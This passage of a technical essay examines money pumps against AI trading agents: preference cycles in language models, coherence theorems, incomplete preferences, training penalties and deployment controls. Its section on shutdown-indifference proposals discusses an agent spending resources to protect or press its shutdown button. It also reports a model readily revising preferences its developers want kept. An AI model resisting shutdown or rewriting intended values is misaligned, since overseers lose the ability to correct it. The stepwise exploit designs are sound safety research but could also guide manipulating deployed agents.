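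Goldstein adds that models do even worse when they sample their answers at random, as chatbots normally do. Sampled answers do often form cycles. When each of the three questions is asked once, the answers form a cycle 20 percent of the time in the example with weights of 3, 2 and 1, 28 percent in Goldstein's own example, and 25 percent for a coin-tosser. With rates this close, a tester who asks each question once can hardly tell a stable preference cycle from an ordinary noisy ranking.

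All of this assumes that each question comes in a separate session. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers, and Goldstein suggests that a good enough model could avoid being money-pumped by making its later answers fit them. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice. A new conversation would remove this protection. The test measures how much the protection helps by running the same offers with and without memory.

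### The dispute over coherent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the strongest opposing view in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted the choices by giving each outcome an average score plus random variation. They found that the preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models, and concluded that such models have meaningful value systems.

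Some later results support them. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested. After averaging, four of the five produced almost the same moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad.

Wasson and colleagues think the agreement is an artifact of averaging. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual cases. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, this reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

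Chawla and colleagues object to the fitted model because it treats every inconsistency as noise around one set of scores. They checked this by hiding some pairs and predicting the tested model's choices on them. Allowing several rankings improved the predictions most for moral dilemmas and isotopes, and little or not at all for jokes and cities. One set of scores may therefore summarize the choices well only in some areas. They note that their method can't fully separate several rankings from noise that affects related items together.

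Part of the dispute comes from using the word "coherent" for different purposes. A single score per outcome can help someone study a model's values if it predicts most of the model's choices. But a trader needs only one cycle, which can exist even when the score's average accuracy is high. On moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking described Gemma 4 31B best, while describing GPT-OSS 20B took the equivalent of almost four. Yet Gemma's choices departed slightly further than GPT-OSS's from what a single noisy ranking allows.

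### Whether models remove their own cycles

An agent that notices a cycle in its preferences might want to remove it. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They used Dominion, a card game in which players repeatedly choose cards to add to their decks. They drew six cards at random, asked the model which card it preferred in each pair, and listed all the cycles in its answers. They then showed the model a cycle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle.

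Across 50 sets of cards, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove the cycle every time, in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Both models are old, and two models are not enough to establish a trend. A card game also has a clear objective, so a cycle there looks like a mistake. A model might be less willing to give up a cycle in matters of taste.

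The experiment recorded only what the models chose when asked. To find out whether the change lasts, a tester can show the agent its cycle, let it choose a ranking, and then repeat the original questions. The cycle will probably return in a new session, because the conversation did not change the model's parameters. Saving the ranking in the agent's instructions might prevent that, and the tester can check by repeating the paid offers.

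Lucassen and colleagues see GPT-4's readiness to change its preferences as a possible danger, because an agent that revises its preferences after reasoning about them might also revise the ones its developers want it to keep. This readiness would also weaken Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, because a capable system that detected its own cycle could stop trading.

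### From cycles to lost money

None of these experiments tried to money-pump a model. *The Innate Economic Preferences* warns that a counterparty could use cycles to take money from an agent's owner, but the study only asked models to choose between portfolios. Song and colleagues' gambles were hypothetical, and Wasson and colleagues' choices had no prices. The experiments show that some models have preference cycles, at least when they answer without reasoning, but they don't show that those models would pay for each step or keep paying after the first circuit.

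In Project Vend, the model lost real money, but the known causes were persuasion and bad pricing, and nobody measured whether its preferences were cyclic. Claude 4.5 Haiku's portfolio choices would be a sensible place to test for cycles and losses together. One in seven of its testable triples was already a cycle, so a tester could start by confirming the largest one and putting a price on each swap.

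## Choosing which coherence guarantee to require

Once tests show how consistent an agent is, the developer has to decide how consistent it needs to be. That means choosing a *coherence guarantee*, a stated property of the agent's choices that should rule out sure losses. There are four main candidates:

1. The agent has no preference cycles among the options that the developer tested.
2. Its choices fit expected utility. In other words, some fixed set of scores exists such that the agent always picks the option with the highest average score.
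3. It never completes a series of trades that ends in a dominated outcome.
4. It never loses more than a fixed total.

| Guarantee | Losses it still allows | Cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles among tested options | Pumps that use other options, or in which the trader pays for a swap | 5,280 questions for twelve options | Ask about every pair |
| Choices fit expected utility | Bad purchases, if the scores are bad | One set of scores has to stand for everyone | Tests can refute it but not prove it |
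| No dominated outcomes | Fees on swaps that never lead back to an earlier holding | A record of past offers and holdings | Compare each new holding with the record |
| Cap on total loss | Anything below the cap | The agent misses good trades once it reaches the cap | Add up the losses |

Checking that an agent has no cycles gives only weak protection against money pumps. The earlier agent with splits of 80, 80 and 70 percent had no cycle, but a trader could still profit from it by paying for one of the swaps.

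Requiring expected utility would rule that out, but it takes far more testing because it covers gambles as well as single items. Twelve options and the 66 even-chance gambles between two of them make 3,003 pairs. At 80 answers per pair, that is about 240,000 questions, and those would test gambles at only one probability.

The last two guarantees concern what the owner has left, so a developer can check them without knowing why the agent traded. If a trader takes 30 cents per circuit, a $5 cap stops the trader after 16 circuits. But if a thousand deployments each have their own $5 cap, the same trader can collect $4,800. The developer also has to decide what counts as a loss, since a shopping agent is supposed to spend money. The cautious choice is to count every fee the agent pays for a swap.

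### The dispute over expected utility

Developers would have a strong reason to require agents to maximize expected utility if only agents that did so could avoid sure losses. Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that only such agents can, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists.

The best-known candidate is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

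- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

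The theorem contains nothing about trades or losses. Thornley makes the same objection to similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. To get from avoiding losses to expected utility, one needs a money-pump argument for each axiom, and Thornley points out that those arguments rest on assumptions an agent might not satisfy.

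Oliver Habryka replied in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* that the title is simply wrong, and that Thornley needs a more compelling argument against completeness. The complaint about the title is mostly about words, since Thornley accepts that the theorems are true and denies only that they show what people cite them for. The point about completeness is more important. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends all four axioms, but the full case for transitivity and continuity relies on completeness. (The argument against preference cycles does not.)

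Even Gustafsson's book doesn't show that an agent must follow expected utility to avoid sure losses. It calls its argument for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument". It also describes an agent that compares gambles by their chance of the worst outcome, breaking ties by the chance of the next-worst. This agent violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no trader can pump it into a sure loss. It might still pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome, so its owner would want a cap on losses.

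### A money pump against incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent prefers one outcome to another only when all ten raters do. The raters disagree about every pair of A, B and C, so the agent has no preference between any two of them. If 10 cents is too little to change any rater's vote, the agent also has no preference between A and B plus 10 cents. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B plus 10 cents, so this agent isn't indifferent. Philosophers call a lack of preference without indifference a *preferential gap*, and preferences that contain one are *incomplete*.

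An agent like this has several sets of scores instead of one. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that when completeness is dropped from a standard list of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the resulting preferences. In the running example, each of the three camps of raters would supply one set of scores, and the agent would prefer X to Y only if X scored higher on all three.

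Gaps are hard to detect in a noisy agent. If a dollar is worth one unit of log-odds, as assumed earlier, adding 10 cents to one option would raise an indifferent agent's chance of choosing it from 50 to 52.5 percent. A tester would need about 1,600 answers to distinguish that from no change.

A simple pump against a gap starts with an agent that holds A. The trader offers to swap B for A, then offers to swap A back for B plus 10 cents from the agent. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and end up with A and 10 cents less. But it might also stop at B, and then the trader has only exchanged B for A. Gustafsson therefore designed a second version, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the agent knows all the offers in advance.

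```
Offer 1: pay 10 cents to keep A, with no further offers
|-- accept: end with A, 10 cents poorer
`-- refuse: still hold A
    Offer 2: pay 20 cents to keep A, with no further offers
    |-- accept: end with A, 20 cents poorer
    `-- refuse: still hold A
        Offer 3: swap A for B
        |-- accept: end with B
        `-- refuse: still hold A
            Offer 4: swap A for B, price 10 cents
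            |-- accept: end with B, 10 cents poorer
            `-- refuse: end with A
```

The agent works backwards and, following a principle of precaution, does not risk a worse outcome when there is no chance of a better one.

1. At offer 4, it might choose either A or B less 10 cents.
2. At offer 3, refusing could therefore lead to B less 10 cents, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B. So it would accept.
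3. At offer 2, it would be choosing between A less 20 cents and B. It has no preference, so it might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could therefore lead to A less 20 cents, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A less 10 cents. So it pays the 10 cents.

The agent has paid for something it could have kept by refusing every offer. As with the upfront pump, Gustafsson can add earlier offers until the first payment is ruinous.

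### Never taking less than an option turned down earlier

In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent pays to protect itself from bad choices it might make later, although nothing forces it to make them. Thornley proposes a rule under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier.

If an agent with this rule refuses to pay 10 cents at offer 1, it won't pay 20 cents for the same thing at offer 2. If it refuses a free B at offer 3, it won't pay for B at offer 4. It can therefore refuse offer 1 without risking a loss later, and then either refuse every other offer and keep A, or take B for free.

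The rule resembles resolute choice, but it only settles choices where the agent has no preference, so it never requires the agent to act against one. The proof of this assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can reason backwards from them.

Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice, that an option turned down earlier is a sunk cost, applies here too. Again, this concerns whether the agent is rational, not whether it keeps its money. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in even one possible situation, however unlikely, but a developer may care a lot about how likely the situation is.

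### The rule in the running example

Suppose the agent treats the raters' unanimous preferences as its own and follows the majority when they disagree. Suppose also that it faces the standard pump at 10 cents per swap, and again that these small payments don't change any rater's vote between different items.

1. The trader offers C for A. The raters disagree and the majority prefers C, so the agent accepts. It has now turned down A.
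2. The trader offers B for C. The majority prefers B, so the agent accepts again.
3. The trader offers A for B. The majority prefers A to B, but accepting would leave the agent with A less 30 cents. All ten raters like that less than the A it could have kept for free, so the agent refuses.

The agent ends up with B and 20 cents less. No available outcome dominates this one, so the rule has prevented a sure loss, but six of the ten raters would rather have kept A.

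The trader can't restart the pump by offering C again, because accepting would leave the agent with C less 30 cents when it has already turned down C less 10 cents. An agent that follows the rule pays for each item at most once and never pays to get back the item it started with. With a 10-cent fee, the most it can pay is 20 cents for three items and $4.90 for fifty. There is no such limit if the trader can keep inventing new items, which is a good reason to add a cap on total loss.

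The rule would not work if "like less" referred to the majority's cyclic preferences. After swapping A for C, the agent couldn't take B, because the majority prefers A to B. It would have to keep C and turn down B. If the trader then offered B again, keeping C would also break the rule, because the majority prefers B to C, so the agent would have no permitted choice.

### The formal version

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result using a condition weaker than transitivity, which rules out any cycle of options where each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. The raters' unanimous preferences meet this condition, but their majority preferences do not.

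Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent at each point considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and excludes any that was strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Without this exclusion, even an agent that reasons backwards from the last choice can end up with a dominated outcome. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result also covers uncertain events, but if the agent doesn't predict its own later choices, its plans must not affect how likely those events are.

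The protection is weaker when offers are unexpected. An agent may refuse an offer and later discover that accepting would have led to something better, though complete preferences wouldn't have helped it either. As unexpected offers accumulate, past refusals rule out more and more choices. Critics call this *trammelling* and worry that the agent will end up behaving as if it had complete preferences.

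Petersen proves a limit on this effect. In the running example, the agent would always remain free to choose among the best-priced versions of A, B and C. But the proof assumes that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. That assumption fails when large sums of money are involved. All ten raters would presumably prefer both A and B to A less $1,000, but they disagree about whether A or B is better.

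### Trades split across sessions and copies

The rule drops the assumption of memorylessness, which *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to, so it works only if the agent knows what it has turned down. A trader who makes each of the three offers in a new session can still take 30 cents from an agent with no record of its trades.

Perfect memory within each copy of the agent isn't enough either. Suppose a company runs three copies that hold A, B and C respectively, and a trader arrives with another C.

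| Trade, at 10 cents each | Copy gives | Copy gets | Raters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first copy | A | C | 7 of 10 |
| With the second copy | B | A | 6 of 10 |
| With the third copy | C | B | 7 of 10 |

The trader leaves with a C and 30 cents. The company still has one A, one B and one C, so it has paid 30 cents to rearrange its own stock. Each copy made one swap that most raters support, and none accepted an item that all ten raters like less than the one it gave up. This is Dougherty's pump with the goods spread over three agents, and the company fits Rabinowicz's phrase "a disunified mind".

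To prevent this, the copies have to share a record and apply the rule to the company's total holdings. The third copy would then refuse its trade, because that trade would leave the company with the same three items and 30 cents less.

### The case for full coherence

An agent with one fixed score per item doesn't need the record. If every copy uses the same scores and accepts a swap only when the gain exceeds the price, a trader can't profit from a circuit of swaps, however the offers are divided among sessions or copies. This is the strongest practical reason to require expected utility, provided the agent reliably follows its scores.

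Weaker requirements can also leave agents open to money pumps in less obvious ways. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider agents with complete and transitive preferences that treat known and unknown odds differently. For example, such an agent might be able to bet on a fair coin or on whether a new supplier will deliver on time, which nobody can put odds on. It prefers a $100 ticket on heads to one on delivery, and a ticket on tails to one on failure.

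The agent then learns whether the two events match (heads with delivery, or tails with failure). If they match, the heads and delivery tickets are worth the same, as are the tails and failure tickets. If they don't match, the heads ticket pays exactly when the failure ticket does, and the tails ticket pays exactly when the delivery ticket does, so an agent that still prefers heads to delivery must prefer failure to tails. The agent therefore knows in advance that, for one of the two pairs, it will stop preferring the coin ticket whatever it learns.

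A trader can exploit this by offering to reveal whether the events match and then let the agent swap its coin ticket for the supplier ticket, plus a small bonus. The agent predicts that it would accept the swap, which it doesn't now want to do, so it pays a small fee to avoid the whole offer. It could have listened, refused the swap and kept its ticket for free. Trading agents will often face unknown odds, so checking only for cycles and gaps would miss this weakness. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that showing that an agent is irrational, and not just exploitable, takes further argument, including a proof that suitable preferences would escape such pumps.

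Agents may also become more coherent even if developers don't require it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a general incentive towards coherence, since an agent can lose things it wants by making incoherent choices. It adds that this incentive may be too weak to matter much. Still, a developer who relies on preferential gaps should check that they persist after further training.

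### The case against it

Coherence doesn't make an agent's goals good. As AI Impacts points out, it is consistent with any behaviour. An agent that gives its owner's money to the first trader who asks is coherent if its score is the trader's bank balance. Philosophers wouldn't call this a money pump, because the agent has lost nothing it values. A guarantee against dominated outcomes should therefore count the owner's money, whatever the agent values.

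A single score also hides disagreement, as it did in the reward model fitted to the ten raters. Requiring expected utility forces the developer to settle such disagreements in advance, even those the agent never has to resolve. The agent that acts on unanimous preferences leaves them unsettled, but it still needs some way to choose when the raters disagree.

Some proposals for agents that accept shutdown depend on incomplete preferences. In Thornley's proposal, the agent has preferences among outcomes with the same shutdown time, but neither a preference nor indifference between outcomes with different shutdown times. The aim is an agent that won't give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown.

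An agent that is indifferent about when it shuts down still has a reason to delay shutdown whenever delay is profitable. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down on Monday with $1 and on Friday with $1, and prefers more money to less. It must then prefer Friday with $2 to Monday with $1. An agent with a preferential gap between the first two options can still lack a preference when the Friday amount rises to $2.

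Whether such an agent could also avoid dominated outcomes is disputed. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objects that Petersen's rule makes the agent pick a plan at the start and then behave as if its preferences were complete. That plan might include protecting or pressing the shutdown button. Petersen answers that an agent that picks B over A today might pick A if it faced the same choice again, so one choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. Wentworth replies that shutdown depends on what the agent actually does, particularly whether it ever spends resources on controlling the button.

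Wentworth is right about what developers need, and Petersen agrees that preferential gaps and the rule aren't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, so the rest of Thornley's proposal has to do that. But a developer who required agents to maximize expected utility would rule out the proposal before anyone could find out whether it works.

### Matching the guarantee to the use

A chatbot that holds no money and can't make purchases doesn't need any of the four guarantees to protect a budget. Cycles in its preferences among jokes or essays don't lose anyone money, and forcing those preferences into one ranking could make it less useful to people who disagree with that ranking. But cycles in its advice about purchases can lose users money. If it recommends phone plan C to users with A, B to users with C, and A to users with B, a user who keeps following its advice could pay three switching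 fees and end up back on A. A developer should check for cycles among products that the chatbot compares often.

A shopping agent that buys one item and stops can't go round a cycle, because it never trades the item back. For this agent, a spending limit matters more than a guarantee against cyclic preferences. If the agent can exchange its purchases later, a test for cycles matters too.

An agent that trades repeatedly with strangers should have both a ban on dominated outcomes and a cap on total loss. The ban stops money pumps, and the cap limits losses from new items, bad prices and persuasion. If several copies trade for the same owner, both guarantees should apply to the owner's combined holdings. Testing for cyclic preferences is still worthwhile because an agent with fewer of them will run into these limits less often.

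Expected utility is a sensible extra requirement when outcomes have a natural single score, such as profit for an agent that trades currencies or electricity. It doesn't suit an agent that chooses a family's holidays or allocates a charity's grants, because people have good reasons to disagree about those choices. It is also incompatible with shutdown designs that depend on preferential gaps. In these cases, developers can still require the ban and the cap, since neither needs a complete ranking.

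## Training and deployment measures that enforce the guarantee

A developer who has chosen a guarantee can change the human labels, the training objective or the deployed system. Better labels and training can make costly trades rarer, but only a check on the trades themselves can rule them out. A developer can add that check without retraining the model.

### Repairing cyclic labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned up 40 million public comparisons, most of them between AI-written responses, and kept 26 million. Their method doesn't search for cycles. It looks for individual labels that conflict with a model they trust:

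1. Language models tag comparisons by task, objectivity and controversy. About a quarter are subjective or contentious, and the team expects most cycles there.
2. The team trains a reward model, finds the human-checked comparisons it gets wrong, and collects new labels for similar ones.
3. A second "gold" reward model, trained only on human-checked comparisons, judges the remaining data. A label stays if it agrees with the gold model and with either the first reward model or a group of AI judges.

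The gold model gives each response one score, so the labels that agree with its scores can't form a cycle among the responses to a prompt. The team either gives the other labels no weight or swaps their winner and loser and puts them back in the data. Human checkers agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the filter kept and 92 percent of those it flipped. Adding flipped comparisons raised the largest reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

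So most of the flips probably corrected mistakes, but the method doesn't distinguish mistakes from real disagreements. Suppose the gold model's scores are the best fit to the ten raters' answers, with B first, C second and A last, and the other models produce the same order. Twelve of the raters' thirty answers conflict with that order. Flipping them would make all ten raters appear to rank the responses B-C-A, although only four do. The other six all prefer A to B, so the repair would erase the majority's preference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling rules may not fully capture minority preferences.

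*Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a method for cleaning up AI judges' comparisons and argues that a comparison is more likely to be wrong if it appears in many cycles. Suppose the correct order of five responses is A-B-C-D-E, but a judge prefers E to B. That error creates three cycles, and no other comparison appears in more than two of them, so the error stands out. Finding the smallest set of comparisons to remove to break every cycle is computationally hard in general, but easy for a handful of responses.

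This reasoning assumes that a correct order exists. It also doesn't help resolve the ten raters' cycle, because each of the three comparisons appears only once. Dropping the narrowest majority, A over B, would again leave the order B-C-A.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. This conclusion is plausible for AI judges, which often pick a winner between equally good answers, but the results are weaker evidence about people who want different things.

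A better rule, based on the repeated comparisons described earlier, is to repair cycles that disappear when raters answer again and keep those that persist. A pairwise preference model can then learn the remaining cycles if it is trained for long enough. Huang and colleagues trained such models on a three-way cycle plus a fourth response that beat all three. Accuracy first rose from 50 to 75 percent as the models learned which response was best, and they learned the cycle only afterwards.

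Label repair also does little to protect a trading agent from money pumps, because it removes cycles only among responses to the same prompt, and each trade offer is a separate prompt.

### Penalizing inconsistent purchases

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing the model on made-up choice problems and penalizing it for inconsistent answers. This needs no human labels, because the test compares the model's answers only with each other.

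For purchases, the test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If an agent buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, its choice suggests that it likes the first at least as much. GARP forbids a chain of such choices from leading back to its start if any basket in the chain would have cost less than the agent spent. Here is a violation with two purchases:

| | Price of X | Price of Y | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
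|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 X and 1 Y | $9 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 X and 4 Y | $10 | $6 |

On each day the agent could have bought the other day's basket for less, so the two choices contradict each other. The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how far the agent's budgets must shrink for the contradiction to disappear. If both budgets fell to just under 8/9, the agent could not have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday, and Monday's choice would no longer reveal a preference for Monday's basket over Tuesday's. The index is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Andrews's penalty is one minus the index, which is about 0.11 here and zero for consistent choices.

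The penalty can understate what a trader could take, because the efficiency index depends only on the link that is easiest to break. The money pump index counts the possible savings on both days, and for these purchases it is 5/19, or 26 percent. But the efficiency index changes smoothly as the agent's choices change, which helps training, while the money pump index can jump. If Tuesday's basket had cost exactly $9 on Monday, the money pump index would be about 21 percent, and at $9.01 it would be zero.

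That exact tie would also make the efficiency index equal 1 even though the choices violate GARP. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties with probability one if the agent spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that problem's prices and income.

The test is appealing mainly because the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. If an agent passes, no further test of the same purchases could show that it isn't maximizing utility, though new purchases could. The utility function might also be a terrible one, which is why Andrews wants the penalty to supplement other training signals.

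As in the tests described earlier, Andrews would keep the model's role fixed and vary the wording of each problem. A second model could search for problems the first one gets wrong. Hard problems may be necessary, because a penalty would have almost nothing to correct on easy ones. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 already averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index when it chose between two goods.

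All of this is a proposal that Andrews did not test in a training experiment. GARP also concerns purchases from a budget, not swaps of one item for another. A developer could apply the same idea to swaps by penalizing the squared cycle sum on made-up offers.

### The same penalty for probabilities

An agent that bets, buys insurance or trades on forecasts can also lose money through inconsistent probabilities. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money for the agent whatever happens. Andrews's second penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked:

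penalty = max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes of Σ *bᵢ*(*eᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ], with Σ|*bᵢ*| ≤ 1

Here *pᵢ* is the agent's stated probability for event *i*, *eᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and *bᵢ* is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that the penalty is zero exactly when the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability.

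Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated this profit for 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, asking each question in a new session. In one particularly bad case, the answers were 40 percent for one range, 38.33 percent for the next and 81.67 percent for the two combined, although the first two add up to only 78.33 percent. Someone who bet a third of a dollar on each of the separate ranges and a third against the combined one would make 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

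The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with the average squared error of the forecasts between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats of a question 95 percent of the time, so random sampling wasn't the main cause of its inconsistency. Prompt wording mattered far more. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of these notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit. Notes that expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling of "around 70%" had the largest effects. Irrelevant details could raise the profit about tenfold, which is worrying because a trader can put anything in a message.

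Adding relevant information didn't always make the forecasts more consistent. A news headline or instructions for making the forecast increased the inconsistency, while a summary of past returns reduced it. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency, so the model could evidently give consistent answers when the related questions appeared together.

### What training has achieved

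Several experiments have trained models on consistent choices or penalized inconsistent ones, but they measured different things.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, fine-tuned Amazon's forecasting model Chronos-2 on artificial shoppers whose purchases all satisfied GARP, then used it to predict the choices of 154 people in a portfolio experiment. Its error was 31 percent lower than the original model's for the next choice and 17 to 18 percent lower over longer periods. The error fell even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. But Chronos-2 predicts other people's choices, so the result gives little evidence about whether an agent's own choices become harder to exploit.

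*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* comes closer to training a trader. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to choose between portfolios based on their value, defined as expected return minus a penalty for risk. Training pushed the log-odds of each choice towards a fixed multiple of the difference between the two portfolios' values. A model that matched this target exactly would have a cycle sum of zero for any set of portfolios.

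The model followed the chosen attitude to risk closely on portfolios it hadn't seen. Before training, 99.4 percent of its testable triples had no cycle. After training, that share was 100 percent for a nearly risk-neutral version but 95.8 percent for a more cautious one, or about one cycle in 24 triples. So a close match to a single formula still left some cycles. Both versions became much better at treating identical portfolios alike. But when a clearly worse third option was added, the cautious version's preference between the original two shifted more than the untrained model's had.

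Training has also made models' probabilities more consistent. In Andrews's survey, one group reduced inconsistencies by fine-tuning directly against them. Another group trained a model only to forecast accurately, and its inconsistencies fell too.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports the most direct test of training against a bettor. It first explains why ordinary training on text might leave a model exploitable. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two camps write in different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly might then give the claim a probability of 60 percent when the question resembles one camp's style and 40 percent when it resembles the other's. A trader who buys a bet on the claim at 40 cents and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents whether the claim is true or false. More text of the same kind would not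 help, because the model already predicts it correctly.

In the experiments, a simulated trader looked for inconsistencies between a claim and its negation, and between two formats of the same question. Training penalized the model for the trader's profit. In the first attempt, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, inconsistency on negations almost vanished, but two of the four training runs damaged the model's ability to tell true from false. A model can avoid every Dutch book by giving every claim a probability of 50 percent, or by being confidently and consistently wrong.

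Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for wrong probabilities on claims with known answers. The table compares the averages of ten runs with those of ten runs trained only to answer factual questions.

| | Facts only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency on negations | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit across question formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |

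The accuracy penalty alone reduced the inconsistency on negations by more than half but did not reduce the differences between formats, which required the trader. Even with both penalties, about a third of the profit across formats remained. One in four runs with seven billion parameters collapsed. Different settings avoided this, but Dragonevskiy tried only four such runs. The larger model was also nearly certain of most answers before training, so its low inconsistency partly reflected overconfidence.

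Dragonevskiy also tried replacing the answers afterwards with the nearest consistent probabilities. This raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7 to 61.2 percent but lowered it on reworded claims from 50.0 to 46.8 percent, so making answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them correct.

These studies tested forecasts, one-word portfolio choices and stated probabilities, so they don't show that the gains carry over to live trades. The earlier finding that models often bet against their own stated beliefs is a reason not to assume that they do. Evidence is also missing for minimax training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found no study that had tested policies trained with Nash learning and related methods against GARP. A developer who uses any of these methods should therefore run the paid offers described earlier both before and after training.

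### Controls on the deployed agent

Controls work best as ordinary software between the agent and its payment account, where a trader can't talk the agent out of them. The table shows how four controls affect the ten-cent pump when the trader keeps repeating the offers. Without any control, the agent pays 30 cents per circuit until its money runs out.

| Control | Condition of the pump that it removes | Most the agent pays |
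|---|---|---|
| Ledger of holdings and refused options | Past trades do not change the next choice | 20 cents |
| Fee limit of 20 cents per item | The agent will pay for each swap | 60 cents |
| One fixed ranking, B-C-A | The adversary can find a cycle | 20 cents |
| Human approval before buying anything back | The adversary controls what the agent compares | 20 cents, if the person refuses |

The ledger enforces the rule about options turned down earlier. It records every position the agent has held or could have held, including its money. If the agent started with A and $100, the software finds that entry and blocks the third swap, which would leave the agent with A and only $99.70.

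A trader can try to get round this by renaming the item, so the software has to recognize that "A, refurbished" is still A. If several copies of the agent trade at once, two of them can each pass the check before either records its trade, so the software has to reserve the ledger entry before a trade goes ahead. The ledger can also block sensible purchases that aren't part of a money pump, such as an office buying more paper when it runs out.

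Recording refused options creates another weakness. Suppose a trader offers B plus $50 for A without intending to deliver, and the agent refuses because the offer looks fraudulent. If the ledger records this as a real option, every honest offer of B will look worse than the fake one, and the software will block them all. The ledger should record only offers that the trader was bound to honour.

**A fee limit** works without any information about the agent's preferences. With a limit of 20 cents per item, the agent can pay for each of A, B and C twice, which allows two full circuits. The limit has to include fees for keeping an item, or it won't stop the upfront pump. A trader can also get around the limit by hiding the fee in a worse exchange rate, or by repeatedly introducing new items, each with its own limit. The cap on total loss covers new items, but it includes hidden fees only if the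 software values the goods independently.

**A fixed choice** helps only if it fixes one ranking of all the items. Making each answer less random would only speed up the losses, as a lower temperature did for the agent with cyclic preferences. An agent with a random policy can draw one ranking at the start and keep it, or the developer can have the agent rank all the items in one prompt and save the result. Using one prompt might also improve consistency, as it did for Andrews and Sarkar's forecasts, although they tested this with only one model.

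With the ranking B-C-A, the agent stops trading once it holds B, but this ranking contradicts the six raters who prefer A to B. The control fails if the agent draws a new ranking in each session, or if a trader offers something that isn't on the list. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one item is than another, so the agent could still pay $5 for an improvement worth a cent.

**Human approval** works only if the person sees the whole series of trades. Someone who is shown one swap at a time may approve all three, as a majority of the raters would. The approval request should show the net result: "You started with A and $100. After this trade you will have A and $99.70."

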